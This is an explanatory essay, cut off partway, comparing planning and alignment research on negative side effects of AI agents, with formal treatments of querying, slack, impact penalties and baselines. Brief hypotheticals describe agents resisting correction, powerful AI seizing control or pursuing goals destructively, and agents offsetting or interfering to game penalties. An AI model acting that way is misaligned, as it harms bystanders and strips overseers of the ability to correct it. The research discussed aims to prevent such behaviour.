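# Side effects of AI agents in planning research and in alignment research

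## The side-effect problem and the two communities that study it

In AI research, a side effect is an unrequested change that an agent causes while carrying out a task. In the standard example, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) used this example to set out a research problem that two communities have since approached from different starting points. The planning community works on automated planning, decision-theoretic planning and multi-agent systems. The alignment community studies how to make AI systems, including systems far more capable than today's, act as their designers intend.

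Many side effects are harmless, such as the robot stirring the air or warming its own motors. A negative side effect is one that people or other agents would rather not have.

A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it. But the agent could also short out electrical sockets or dent walls, and nobody can list every such hazard. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective function that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that optimizes such a function will accept major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny advantage at its task. The designer wanted something closer to "move the box, within the limits of common sense", but nobody knows how to formalize the second half of that instruction.

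Amodei and colleagues gave two reasons to look for a general remedy rather than rely on each designer to write a better objective for each robot. They argued that side effects should be bad on average, because the present state of the world partly reflects what people want and disturbances tend to move it away from that. They also argued that side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so a remedy that works for one might work for the other. Both reasons were conjectures. The paper sketched five proposals, which it called preliminary: define a penalty for changing the environment, learn such a penalty from many tasks, penalize the agent's potential for influence, have the agent take account of other agents' interests, or leave it uncertain about its own reward.

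The paper also classified accidents by where the design went wrong. It put side effects under a wrong objective function, an error that remains "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". Errors that come from poor training data or from a model too crude for the world went under other headings. The planning community's own survey, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), does not accept this division and gives a different cause. It traces side effects to the limits of the agent's model, and it includes cases in which the objective matches what the user wants.

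### Markov decision processes

Most papers in both communities state the problem using a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice. An MDP has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that give the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later reward worth less than earlier reward.

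A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in a given state and follows the policy from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s, \pi\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. An optimal policy has the highest value in every state. If the agent already has $T$ and $R$, it can compute such a policy by planning; a reinforcement learning agent has to find one through experience.

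In the vase example, suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 when the box arrives, the straight path through the vase takes four steps, the detour takes six, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. The straight path is then worth $0.95^3$, about 0.86, and the detour $0.95^5$, about 0.77, so the optimal policy breaks the vase to save two steps. A single penalty of 0.1, charged on the second step when the vase falls, lowers the value of the straight path to about 0.76, which is enough to make the robot take the detour, but someone has to think of the vase to include the penalty.

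It also takes a state that includes the vase. Researchers usually describe a state by a list of features, called the agent's state representation, such as the robot's position, the box's position and whether the vase is whole. If the list omits the vase, both paths lead to the same state in the robot's model, and any measure of how much the world has changed is the same for both.

### Symbolic planning and the frame problem

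Part of the planning community works with a different formalism. In symbolic planning a state is a list of true facts, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, presented a problem solver whose name has stuck to the standard notation. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, define a STRIPS problem by four things: a finite set of facts $F$, an initial state $I$ (the facts true at the start), a set of actions $A$ and a goal $G$ (the facts that must be true at the end). Planners call these changeable facts fluents. Each action has a precondition list, an add list and a delete list. The planner may use an action only in a state that contains all its preconditions, and the new state is then

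$$\delta(s, a) = (s \setminus \mathrm{Del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{Add}(a)$$

In words: strike out the facts on the delete list and write in the facts on the add list.

In the room example, "box on the left" and "vase whole" are true at the start, and the goal is "box on the right". The action "push straight across" requires "box on the left", adds "box on the right", and deletes both "box on the left" and "vase whole". Two other actions, performed in sequence, move the box round the vase without deleting "vase whole". A planner that prefers short plans will choose the single push, which reaches the goal but destroys the vase.

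An action doesn't change any fact missing from its add and delete lists. Classical planning also assumes that nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself, so the plan's actions cause every change in the modelled world.

This rule of persistence is one answer to the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* defines the technical form of the problem as how to describe in logic what actions change without also writing down the many obvious things they leave alone. For example, the statements that painting an object changes its colour and that moving it changes its position do not imply, in classical logic, that a freshly painted object keeps its colour when somebody moves it. With $M$ actions and $N$ properties, a designer might need almost $M \times N$ extra statements about what actions leave unchanged, whereas people assume by common sense that things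 stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Researchers in logic-based AI now regard the technical problem as more or less solved.

The side-effect problem is related to the frame problem and easily confused with it. The frame problem concerns what an action *does* leave unchanged, while the side-effect problem concerns what the agent *should* leave unchanged. If an action's lists don't mention a vase, the planner predicts that the vase will survive the action, which may be wrong. If the goal doesn't mention the vase, the planner doesn't favor plans that keep it intact. Either omission can lead a robot to break the vase, which is one reason people can disagree about what went wrong.

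Klassen and colleagues suggest that classical planning researchers overlooked incomplete objectives for a related reason. People usually design symbolic domains by hand for a specific task, often without the symbols needed to describe side effects. Klassen and colleagues expect the issue to become more pressing if planners start using general-purpose domains, perhaps learned from data, that describe far more of an action's effects.

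### Telling the communities apart

Method, venue and stated motive together place most papers in one community or the other.

Planning papers typically start from an explicit model, compute a policy or plan from it, and use human feedback to fill in what the model lacks. Alignment papers typically start from a reward function and subtract a general penalty for impact. In reviewing earlier work on MDPs, Klassen and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between papers in which the agent interacts with a person to learn which side effects are negative and papers that use no human feedback.

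A paper's venue is a rougher guide to its community. Planning papers on side effects have appeared in the main proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), and at the main conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. Alignment papers have appeared at machine-learning conferences, at a conference on AI and ethics, at safety workshops and on web forums. One of those safety workshops took place at IJCAI, so the conference name alone is weak evidence of which community a paper belongs to.

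The two communities are motivated by harms of different scale. LessWrong's *Impact Regularization*, a topic page on a forum where many alignment researchers post, describes the aim as reducing the risk from a powerful AI, and mentions that highly capable systems could permanently take control of the future away from people. Saisubramanian and colleagues focus on side effects that are significant but not catastrophic, such as a self-driving car soaking pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. In their view, designers already test for catastrophic side effects but overlook these milder ones.

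Motive is nonetheless the weakest of these signs. Amodei and colleagues, whose paper the alignment community treats as a starting point, thought that talk of superintelligence often made discussions of accidents less precise, and they preferred to discuss practical problems in machine learning. Klassen and colleagues work in symbolic planning and published at AAAI, yet they open with the vase and with Stuart Russell's robot that kills everyone on its way to fetch coffee. A reader who judged by motive alone could easily assign each paper to the other community.

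A fair number of papers fall between the two communities or belong to both. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* draws on alignment papers, applies their ideas to planning, and considers how a plan affects other agents. Its authors have begun to extend that last idea to reinforcement learning. *Be Considerate* (2021) also draws on papers from both communities. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah and colleagues share the alignment community's concerns, but they infer what people want from how people have already arranged their surroundings, which is closer to learning a missing piece of the objective than to penalizing change.

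### Main works since 2016

- **2016:** Amodei and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in June.
- **2017:** Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein published *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, followed in November.
- **2018:** Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh published their first paper on querying people about side effects, at IJCAI. Alexander Turner posted *Towards a New Impact Measure* on LessWrong in September.
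- **2019:** *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* came out in February. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues presented *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* at the IJCAI safety workshop.
- **2020:** Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*; Sandhya Saisubramanian, Ece Kamar and Shlomo Zilberstein published *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*; and Zhang, Durfee and Singh published a second querying paper. Krakovna and colleagues followed in October with *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), and Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli with *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. The planning community's survey dates from the same year.
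- **2021:** Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, reviewed the alignment side. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein published *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, and *Be Considerate* appeared in June.
- **2022:** Klassen and colleagues presented *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* at AAAI. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) came out in June.
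- **2023 to 2025:** Discussion continued on LessWrong, with a question in December 2023 about whether impact regularization might arise by default, a post by Roland Pihlakas in January 2025 on agents with several objectives to keep in balance, and a proposal for neural networks in April 2025. A forum index leaves out most conference papers, so it is no guide to how much either community published in these years.

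### Three points of difference

One difference between the two communities is what they assume the agent knows about the world. A penalty for change can only cover features that the agent represents. Saisubramanian and colleagues stress that an agent's representation may include only what its assigned task requires. In much alignment work, researchers assume the representation is adequate and study what to measure in it.

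The two communities also differ on how much the agent should ask people. In planning research, agents ask a person which features they may change, or they learn from feedback and then give up some task performance to avoid harm, up to a permitted amount called the slack. The best-known measures in alignment research, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, score how the agent's actions affect what it can still reach or achieve, and they don't require a person to label each side effect.

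The two communities also differ in how capable and dangerous an agent they have in mind. If a household robot damages a rug, its owner can complain and the manufacturer can correct the robot. An agent able to resist correction may not allow this, in which case a method that depends on learning from the first few mistakes is of little use.

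## The planning view: an incomplete model, corrected with human help

Planning researchers start from the fact that no model of the world is complete. Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur in addition to the intended ones when the agent operates in the open world, where its designers could not fully specify the conditions. Designers model what the task requires and test the agent on that task, so the consequences of what they left out appear after deployment.

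Two of the cases in the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues involve robot vacuum cleaners. One in Florida ran over animal feces and kept cleaning, smearing them around the house. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. According to the survey, the second hazard emerged only once people in Asia were using the product. Tests in homes where everyone sleeps in a bed would probably not have revealed it. Designers miss such effects partly because they are hard to foresee and partly because real homes and streets differ from test sites. People also differ in what they mind, and a development team may not share its customers' habits.

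### Side effects without misalignment

In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues define a value alignment problem as a mismatch between an agent's objective and human values. They accept that misaligned systems are more likely to cause negative side effects, but deny that a negative side effect always indicates misalignment. Their main example is a group of self-driving cars in Boston. The designers had programmed the cars not to run into obstacles, so the cars stopped when local seagulls stood in the street and refused to move. Avoiding obstacles is exactly what the users wanted, but the cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward, startle the birds and drive on. The developers later solved the problem by adding that knowledge.

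The car's model is missing how seagulls react when a car creeps towards them, which in a Markov decision process belongs to the transition probabilities $T$. Even with a perfect reward function, one that weighed delay, other drivers and the birds just as its owner would, the car would still stop, because in its model it can't move forward without hitting the birds. This is a good case for the planning view because no improvement to the objective would have helped.

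A car that stops for seagulls is a less typical case of a side effect because it also fails at its own task. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that such failures are relatively easy to identify, and that most research concerns side effects that leave the task intact, as when a car splashes pedestrians but still arrives on time. Even a car with an excellent model of how water moves would splash them if its reward function didn't penalize splashing. Alignment researchers would call that a gap in the objective, while Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute it to the limited scope of the agent's model, which does not account for the undesirability of splashing people.

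Both descriptions are correct, because the MDP that planners call the agent's model includes the reward function. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the word "model" covers. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) went further and defined negative side effects as "undesired, unmodeled effects", which makes every one a gap in the model by definition. The seagull example is better evidence, because there the two diagnoses require different repairs.

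The survey contains a second argument against equating side effects with misalignment. If every road to the destination has puddles, some splashing is unavoidable, and a user who understands this may accept the car as it is. Saisubramanian and colleagues conclude that there is then no value alignment problem, even though the side effect persists. This argument is weaker than the seagull argument because it relies only on the user's consent, and the pedestrians who get splashed have not given theirs.

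Some gaps in a model are deliberate. In *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019) studied planners that save time by ignoring some of an action's possible outcomes. In their example, a robot on a sidewalk has a 0.1 chance of sliding into the street when moving fast and a 0.02 chance when moving slowly. If the model leaves out sliding, a robot that slides has no planned action and must replan in the street. They count replanning as a negative side effect when it happens in a state that people have marked as unsafe for it. Their remedy keeps all outcomes for states from which the robot is fairly likely to reach an unsafe one (an estimated probability of at least 0.25 in the experiments) and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. In tests on electric-vehicle charging, using data from a university campus, and on two standard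 planning problems, they report significantly fewer side effects with no loss of speed.

### Asking which features may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, IJCAI 2018) describes an agent that knows the complete MDP, including every transition probability, but does not know which changes its user would mind. "Incomplete knowledge", the phrase in the survey's title, fits this agent better than "incomplete model".

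The agent sorts the features of its state into those it may freely change, those it must never change and those it is unsure about. It treats every feature in doubt as locked until the user permits a change. To find the best policy under these restrictions, it solves a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem:

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x(s,a)=0 \ \text{ whenever a locked feature has changed in } s$$

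Here $x(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for doing so. A further constraint keeps the values of $x$ consistent with the transition probabilities, so that they describe behavior the agent can carry out.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route crosses a carpet and dirties it. Two slower routes each require the robot to move a different box and open a door. The slowest route avoids all the boxes but still requires opening the door. The user knows which boxes hold fragile things, but the robot doesn't.

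The room also contains a third box and another door that no sensible route would disturb, and asking about them would waste the user's time. To find the relevant features, the robot first plans as if it could change any feature in doubt, and this plan dirties the carpet. It then plans again with changes to the carpet forbidden, and the new plan changes one box and the first door. It keeps planning with different combinations of the features it has found forbidden, until no plan changes a new one. In the worst case the number of combinations doubles with each relevant feature, but in this example a pruning rule lets the robot skip 11 of the 16 combinations.

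Zhang and colleagues then suppose that the robot may interrupt the user once, with a question about at most $k$ features. They choose the question by minimax regret. Let $u(Q,C)$ be the value of the best policy open to the robot after it has asked about the features in $Q$, if $C$ is the set of features that the user really regards as free to change. The maximum regret of asking $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{MR}(Q)=\max_{Q',\,C}\,\bigl[u(Q',C)-u(Q,C)\bigr]$$

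where $Q'$ ranges over all other questions of the same size. In words, it is the most the robot could lose by asking $Q$ when some other question would have served it better. The robot asks the question for which this figure is smallest.

Suppose the robot has a safe route worth 2, a route across carpet A worth 10 and a route across carpet B worth 8. It may ask about one feature. If it asks about A, the worst case is that A is locked and B was free, which leaves it with 2 instead of 8, a regret of 6. If it asks about B, the worst case leaves it with 2 instead of 10, a regret of 8, so it should ask about A. A better route that required both moving a box and opening a door would not affect the choice, because one question could not establish that both changes are allowed.

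Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 randomly generated rooms, each a 6-by-6 grid with ten carpets of unknown status and at least one route that avoided them all. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A greedy rule from earlier research did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few features, but it fell behind as that number grew. Choosing questions carefully helped most when there were ten relevant features and the robot could ask about four. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

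Saisubramanian and colleagues describe this work differently in their survey. They write that the agent looks for a policy with all uncertain features locked, follows it if one exists, and asks the user only if none does. In the original paper, an agent that already has a safe policy asks the minimax-regret question to find a better one. Zhang and colleagues mention that an agent without a safe policy could keep asking until it finds one, but they solved that problem in a separate paper by a different method.

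Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, start with a robot that knows of no safe way to reach its goal. Standing still would do no harm, but the robot must also reach the goal. It asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it tells the user so. It uses prior probabilities for the user's answers, rather than minimax regret, to try to keep the expected number of questions low.

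Each possible route is a set of features that must all be free, so the robot can prove that no safe policy exists by finding one locked feature in every route. It also lists the blocking sets, the smallest sets of features that would close every route if all of them were locked. If at least one feature in every blocking set is free, a safe policy exists. The simpler of their two rules scores each feature $\phi$ by the progress it is likely to bring towards either proof:

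$$h(\phi)=p_F(\phi)\,\frac{b(\phi)}{B}+p_L(\phi)\,\frac{n(\phi)}{N}$$

The feature $\phi$ is free with probability $p_F$ and locked with probability $p_L$. It belongs to $b(\phi)$ of the $B$ blocking sets still open, and $n(\phi)$ of the $N$ routes still open use it.

Zhang and colleagues give an example with two routes. Both routes change feature 1. The upper route also changes feature 2, and the lower route also changes feature 3. The blocking sets are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. If feature 1 has a 0.5 chance of being free and the others each have a 0.6 chance, feature 1 scores 0.75 and each of the others scores 0.5. The robot therefore asks about feature 1 first and needs 1.7 questions on average. A robot that pursued whichever route was most likely to be safe would begin with feature 2 or 3 and need 2.24 questions on average.

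This rule can choose poorly when one outcome is much likelier than the other. If feature 1 is almost certainly free and the others are almost certainly locked, the robot does better to seek proof that the task is impossible right away. A second rule handles this case by estimating how many questions remain after each possible answer, but it needs more computation. In random 6-by-6 rooms with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules came close to the smallest possible average number of questions. Computing the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either rule needed.

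Both papers make the strong assumptions that the robot learns nothing about one feature from the user's answer about another, and that the robot and user share the same list of features. The safety guarantee also depends on the user answering correctly.

### Completing the task within a slack

A robot that gives up when every route does some damage is of limited use to an owner who would tolerate a little dirt. It also needs a list of doubtful features. The agent in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) needs neither a harmless route nor such a list. It starts with no knowledge of its side effects, learns a penalty for them from feedback, and then reduces them as far as it can without giving up more than a slack $\delta$ in task performance.

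The agent has two reward functions, its original $R_1$ for the task and a learned $R_N$ for side effects, and it never adds them together. They may not share a unit (minutes spent pushing a box, say, and the cost of cleaning a rug), and keeping them apart protects the part of the model that already works. The task has priority. If $V_1^*(s_0)$ is the best task value obtainable from the starting state, the agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest expected side-effect penalty that satisfies

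$$V_1^*(s_0)-V_1^{\pi}(s_0)\le\delta$$

Users can set $\delta$ by their own tolerance. Saisubramanian and colleagues also show how to calculate the least slack that would avoid side effects altogether, once the agent knows which actions cause them:

1. Solve the task as usual, which gives $V_1^*(s_0)$.
2. Disable every action that causes a negative side effect and solve the task again, which gives $\hat V_1^*(s_0)$.
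3. Set $\delta=|V_1^*(s_0)-\hat V_1^*(s_0)|$, or infinity if the second problem has no solution.

In the vase example, the slack is the value of the straight path less that of the detour, $0.95^3-0.95^5$, or about 0.08.

To solve the two objectives in order, the agent first works out which actions are good enough for the task and then chooses among them to reduce side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues state the filter as

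$$A_2(s)=\{a : \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a')-Q_1(s,a)\le(1-\gamma)\,\delta\}$$

where $Q_1(s,a)$ is the task value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ ensures that small losses at many steps cannot add up to more than $\delta$. Taken literally, the filter is stricter than the overall limit. In the vase example it allows a loss of only about 0.004 per choice, but the robot loses the whole 0.08 at the moment it turns off the straight path. The filter would rule out the detour that the slack was meant to permit. The proof that the three-step procedure finds the minimum slack compares the values of whole policies, so it does not settle this point.

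Another weakness, which Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge, is that the agent uses all its slack even for a trivial gain. For example, it might give up half of its task value when giving up a quarter would leave a side-effect penalty of only three units.

The agent can learn the penalty in several ways. If the feedback contains no exact figure, it records a fixed penalty $k$. In the experiments, $k$ was the largest penalty in the problem.

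| Feedback | What the agent receives | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | The exact penalty for randomly chosen actions in randomly chosen states | That penalty |
| Approval | A yes or no for such actions; a lenient reviewer objects only to severe harm | 0 for yes, $k$ for no |
| Corrections | A person watches it work, stops it and names an acceptable action | 0 for the named action, $k$ for all others in that state |
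| Demonstrations | A few complete runs of the task by a person | $k$ wherever its own policy would have acted differently |
| Exploration | Penalties it incurs by trying random actions in a simulator | Those penalties |

A random forest, a statistical model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicts the penalty for situations the agent has not encountered. The agent plans again using these predictions.

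Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated domains, using five 15-by-15 grids for each. In the first, an agent pushes a box to a goal, and each action takes one unit of time. Pushing the box over one kind of surface incurs a penalty of 10, over another kind 5, and elsewhere none. In the second, an agent drives a car, and each fast move counts 1 against it and each slow move 2. Driving fast through a puddle incurs a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are near and 5 otherwise.

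Corrections needed the fewest samples, because each one gives the agent an acceptable action where its own policy went wrong. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty after 500 samples. Lenient approval did less well, because it gives no information about mild harm. Demonstrations did better than no feedback, but they did not reliably remove side effects even when the agent received more of them, because they cover only the states the demonstrator visited.

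The calculated slack was small, typically within 15% of the expected task cost. As Saisubramanian and colleagues raised the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated figure, the side-effect penalty tended to fall, while the task cost barely changed. Where every route for the box did some damage, no finite slack could prevent all damage, so they allowed a slack of 15%. Strict approval was less useful in this case because an agent that records the same penalty for all harm cannot choose the milder kind.

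These results show that the parts of the method work together, but the learning problem was easy. In the driving domain, the agent learned the penalty from its speed, whether a puddle was present and whether a pedestrian was present, which give at most eight combinations. The method assumes that side effects correlate with features the agent already represents, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) state in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, a short version of the work. They also assume that the agent's model is good enough for the task itself. In their survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that research on side effects relies on toy domains for evaluation, and they set up a public repository of real incidents in the hope of more realistic tests.

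The 2022 paper's comparison with alignment research is also limited. Saisubramanian and colleagues included relative reachability as a baseline, but its assumptions did not hold in their setting, so they replaced its measure of change with a penalty learned from random queries. This version performed poorly, although with a perfect model of the side effects it sometimes matched an agent that knew all of them in advance. The experiment shows that the altered baseline depends on an accurate penalty, but it provides little evidence about relative reachability as originally designed.

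### Changing the surroundings

Learning from feedback works poorly when the agent cannot perceive the features that determine whether an action is penalized. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed surface type from the box-pushing agent's features, and puddles and pedestrians from the car's. The same action then brought a penalty on some occasions but not others, for reasons the agents could not detect, and they performed worse.

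For such cases they propose environment shaping, in which the agent keeps its model and a person alters the surroundings. The agent shows the person some sample runs of its policy. The person uses these to estimate the harm and chooses the change that prevents the most harm after subtracting the cost of making it. The change might be covering the rug with a protective sheet or moving the vase into a corner. The agent then plans again, and the person undoes the change if the agent can no longer complete its task within its slack or if the harm has not fallen. In a box-pushing test with 24 possible changes, at most five sample runs were enough to find one that removed the side effects without worsening the agent's performance on its task, although the agent's features included neither rug nor vase. In a driving test with potholes, considering every available change removed the side effects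 after ten sample runs, but considering only four left some. Shaping can also remove side effects that no policy could have avoided in the original surroundings. It requires a person who controls the surroundings and can predict the agent's behavior from a few runs. Saisubramanian and colleagues also assume a single agent that repeats one task. They warn that a permanent change could cause new side effects when the agent takes on other work, and that even a temporary change could interfere with other agents.

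## The alignment view: an incomplete objective, restrained by a general penalty

The planning methods depend on a person who can recognize harm, such as a user who knows which boxes are fragile or an owner who covers the rug. Alignment researchers have looked for a restraint that works when nobody has thought of the harm in advance. Their strongest argument is that nobody can list everything that matters, and that the list gets longer as the agent gets more powerful. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) considers the goals "filter spam in this account" and "cure this person's cancer". A weak system will probably pursue these as intended. A very powerful one could stop the spam by shutting down the internet and get rid of the cancer by destroying every cell in the patient's body. The designer can add "and don't kill anyone", but must then also rule out imprisoning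 people, making them miserable, and every other harm the system becomes able to cause.

Lindner and colleagues explain why a penalty for changing the world might be a reasonable substitute for a list of side effects to avoid. They split the reward that a designer should have written into a task reward and an environment reward, which covers how the agent should treat everything else. Designers find the task reward easier to write, because the task is their reason for building the agent. The environment reward is much harder to write, but "leave things as they are" roughly approximates it because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, which is the idea behind *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

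Lindner and colleagues consider only side effects that would still occur if the agent had an optimal policy for its reward function. This excludes the cars that stopped for seagulls, because under an optimal policy they would have edged forward. So, to some extent, the two communities use "side effects" to mean different failures.

### The general form

Most proposals subtract a penalty from the task reward:

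$$R(s_t)=R_{\text{task}}(s_t)-\lambda\, d(s_t,b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state at time $t$, and $b_t$ is the baseline state the agent compares it with. The deviation measure $d$ expresses the difference between them as a number, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that number counts against the task. A designer has to choose the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight.

The agent can still cause effects that its task requires, because they are penalized rather than forbidden. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a robot that could walk around a vase with one that has to break eggs to make an omelette. Both would do something irreversible by default, but only the second has to. In the room example, a penalty of 0.1 was enough to make the robot take the detour. If there were no detour, it would break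 the vase, because it would do better to accept the penalty than to forgo a reward of 1.

### A world in which the AI was never turned on

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is the world in which nobody switched the AI on. To give this world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The AI should make the world given $X$ resemble the world given $\neg X$, in which it stayed off.

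The difficulty is that everything has some impact. Even a slight movement of air changes the weather eventually, so the two worlds will differ in countless details. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing each world $w$ only by a list $V_w$ of millions or billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that the AI's existence makes to the probability of any set of values:

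$$d=\max_w\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid \neg X)\bigr|$$

The measurements must be so numerous and varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them, but they don't have to be things people care about. Using probabilities also keeps chaotic effects from adding much to the penalty. If an AI swings a close election by serving a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits, the effect is large, but nobody could have predicted its direction, so the probabilities barely change.

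They also suggest taking a large set of utility functions and checking that the AI's existence makes little difference to the expected value of any of them. Attainable utility preservation, described below, uses a similar idea.

Armstrong and Levinstein did not run experiments, and they warn that the penalty's weight may be hard to set safely. The obvious method is to start with a weight so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But a million small reductions might produce no action, and the next one might produce dangerous behavior. There may be no safe weight in between, because even news that the AI had done anything could change economic policy or the future of AI research.

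Their remedies allow the effects that people want. In one remedy, two AIs called Alice and Bob help to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. Alice computes one coordinate, and her objective counts only worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so her answer has little impact. Bob computes the other coordinate, and his objective counts only worlds in which Alice is off. Together they deflect the asteroid. The scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other working.

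### Three baselines and a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues turned these ideas into penalties they could test. In their main example, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works for the vase, which was whole at the start, but it fails when something other than the agent changes the world. In another test, a belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

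The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But the vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put the vase back on to break. This is called offsetting, where the agent undoes the consequences of its own actions to bring the world back towards the baseline.

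*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to remove this incentive. At each step, the agent compares the result of its action with what would happen if it did nothing at that step only. Once the vase is off the belt, it stays whole if the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no further penalty for keeping it whole.

This baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent incurs no penalty. The agent therefore simulates two futures at each step, one in which it acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing from the start. Lindner and colleagues object that these simulations, called inaction rollouts, misjudge actions that belong to a sequence.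 For example, an agent considering a jump has to assume that it will do nothing to land safely.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. If it stops steering, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car doesn't count as a side effect when compared with doing nothing. Lindner and colleagues conclude that a baseline should represent safe behavior, and that nobody knows how to design one for tasks that need continuous control. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* argues instead that the baseline only has to filter out events the agent didn't cause, so it may have bad outcomes. That is reasonable for a robot standing in a kitchen, but it doesn't help with a driver who lets go of the wheel, because letting go would cause the crash.

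### Relative reachability

Earlier work on safe exploration often measured deviation by how hard it was to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\rho(x;y)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1. If $\gamma_r$ is 1, reachability is the probability of getting there at all. The old penalty is $1-\rho(s_t;b_t)$. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking another hundred.

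Relative reachability instead considers every state in the set $S$ and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;b_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\bigl(\rho(b_t;s)-\rho(s_t;s),\,0\bigr)$$

Suppose a room has two vases and the state records only whether each is whole, so there are four states. With $\gamma_r=1$, a robot can reach all four while both vases are whole, two after it breaks one vase, and one after it breaks both. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both, while the old measure gives 1 in either case.

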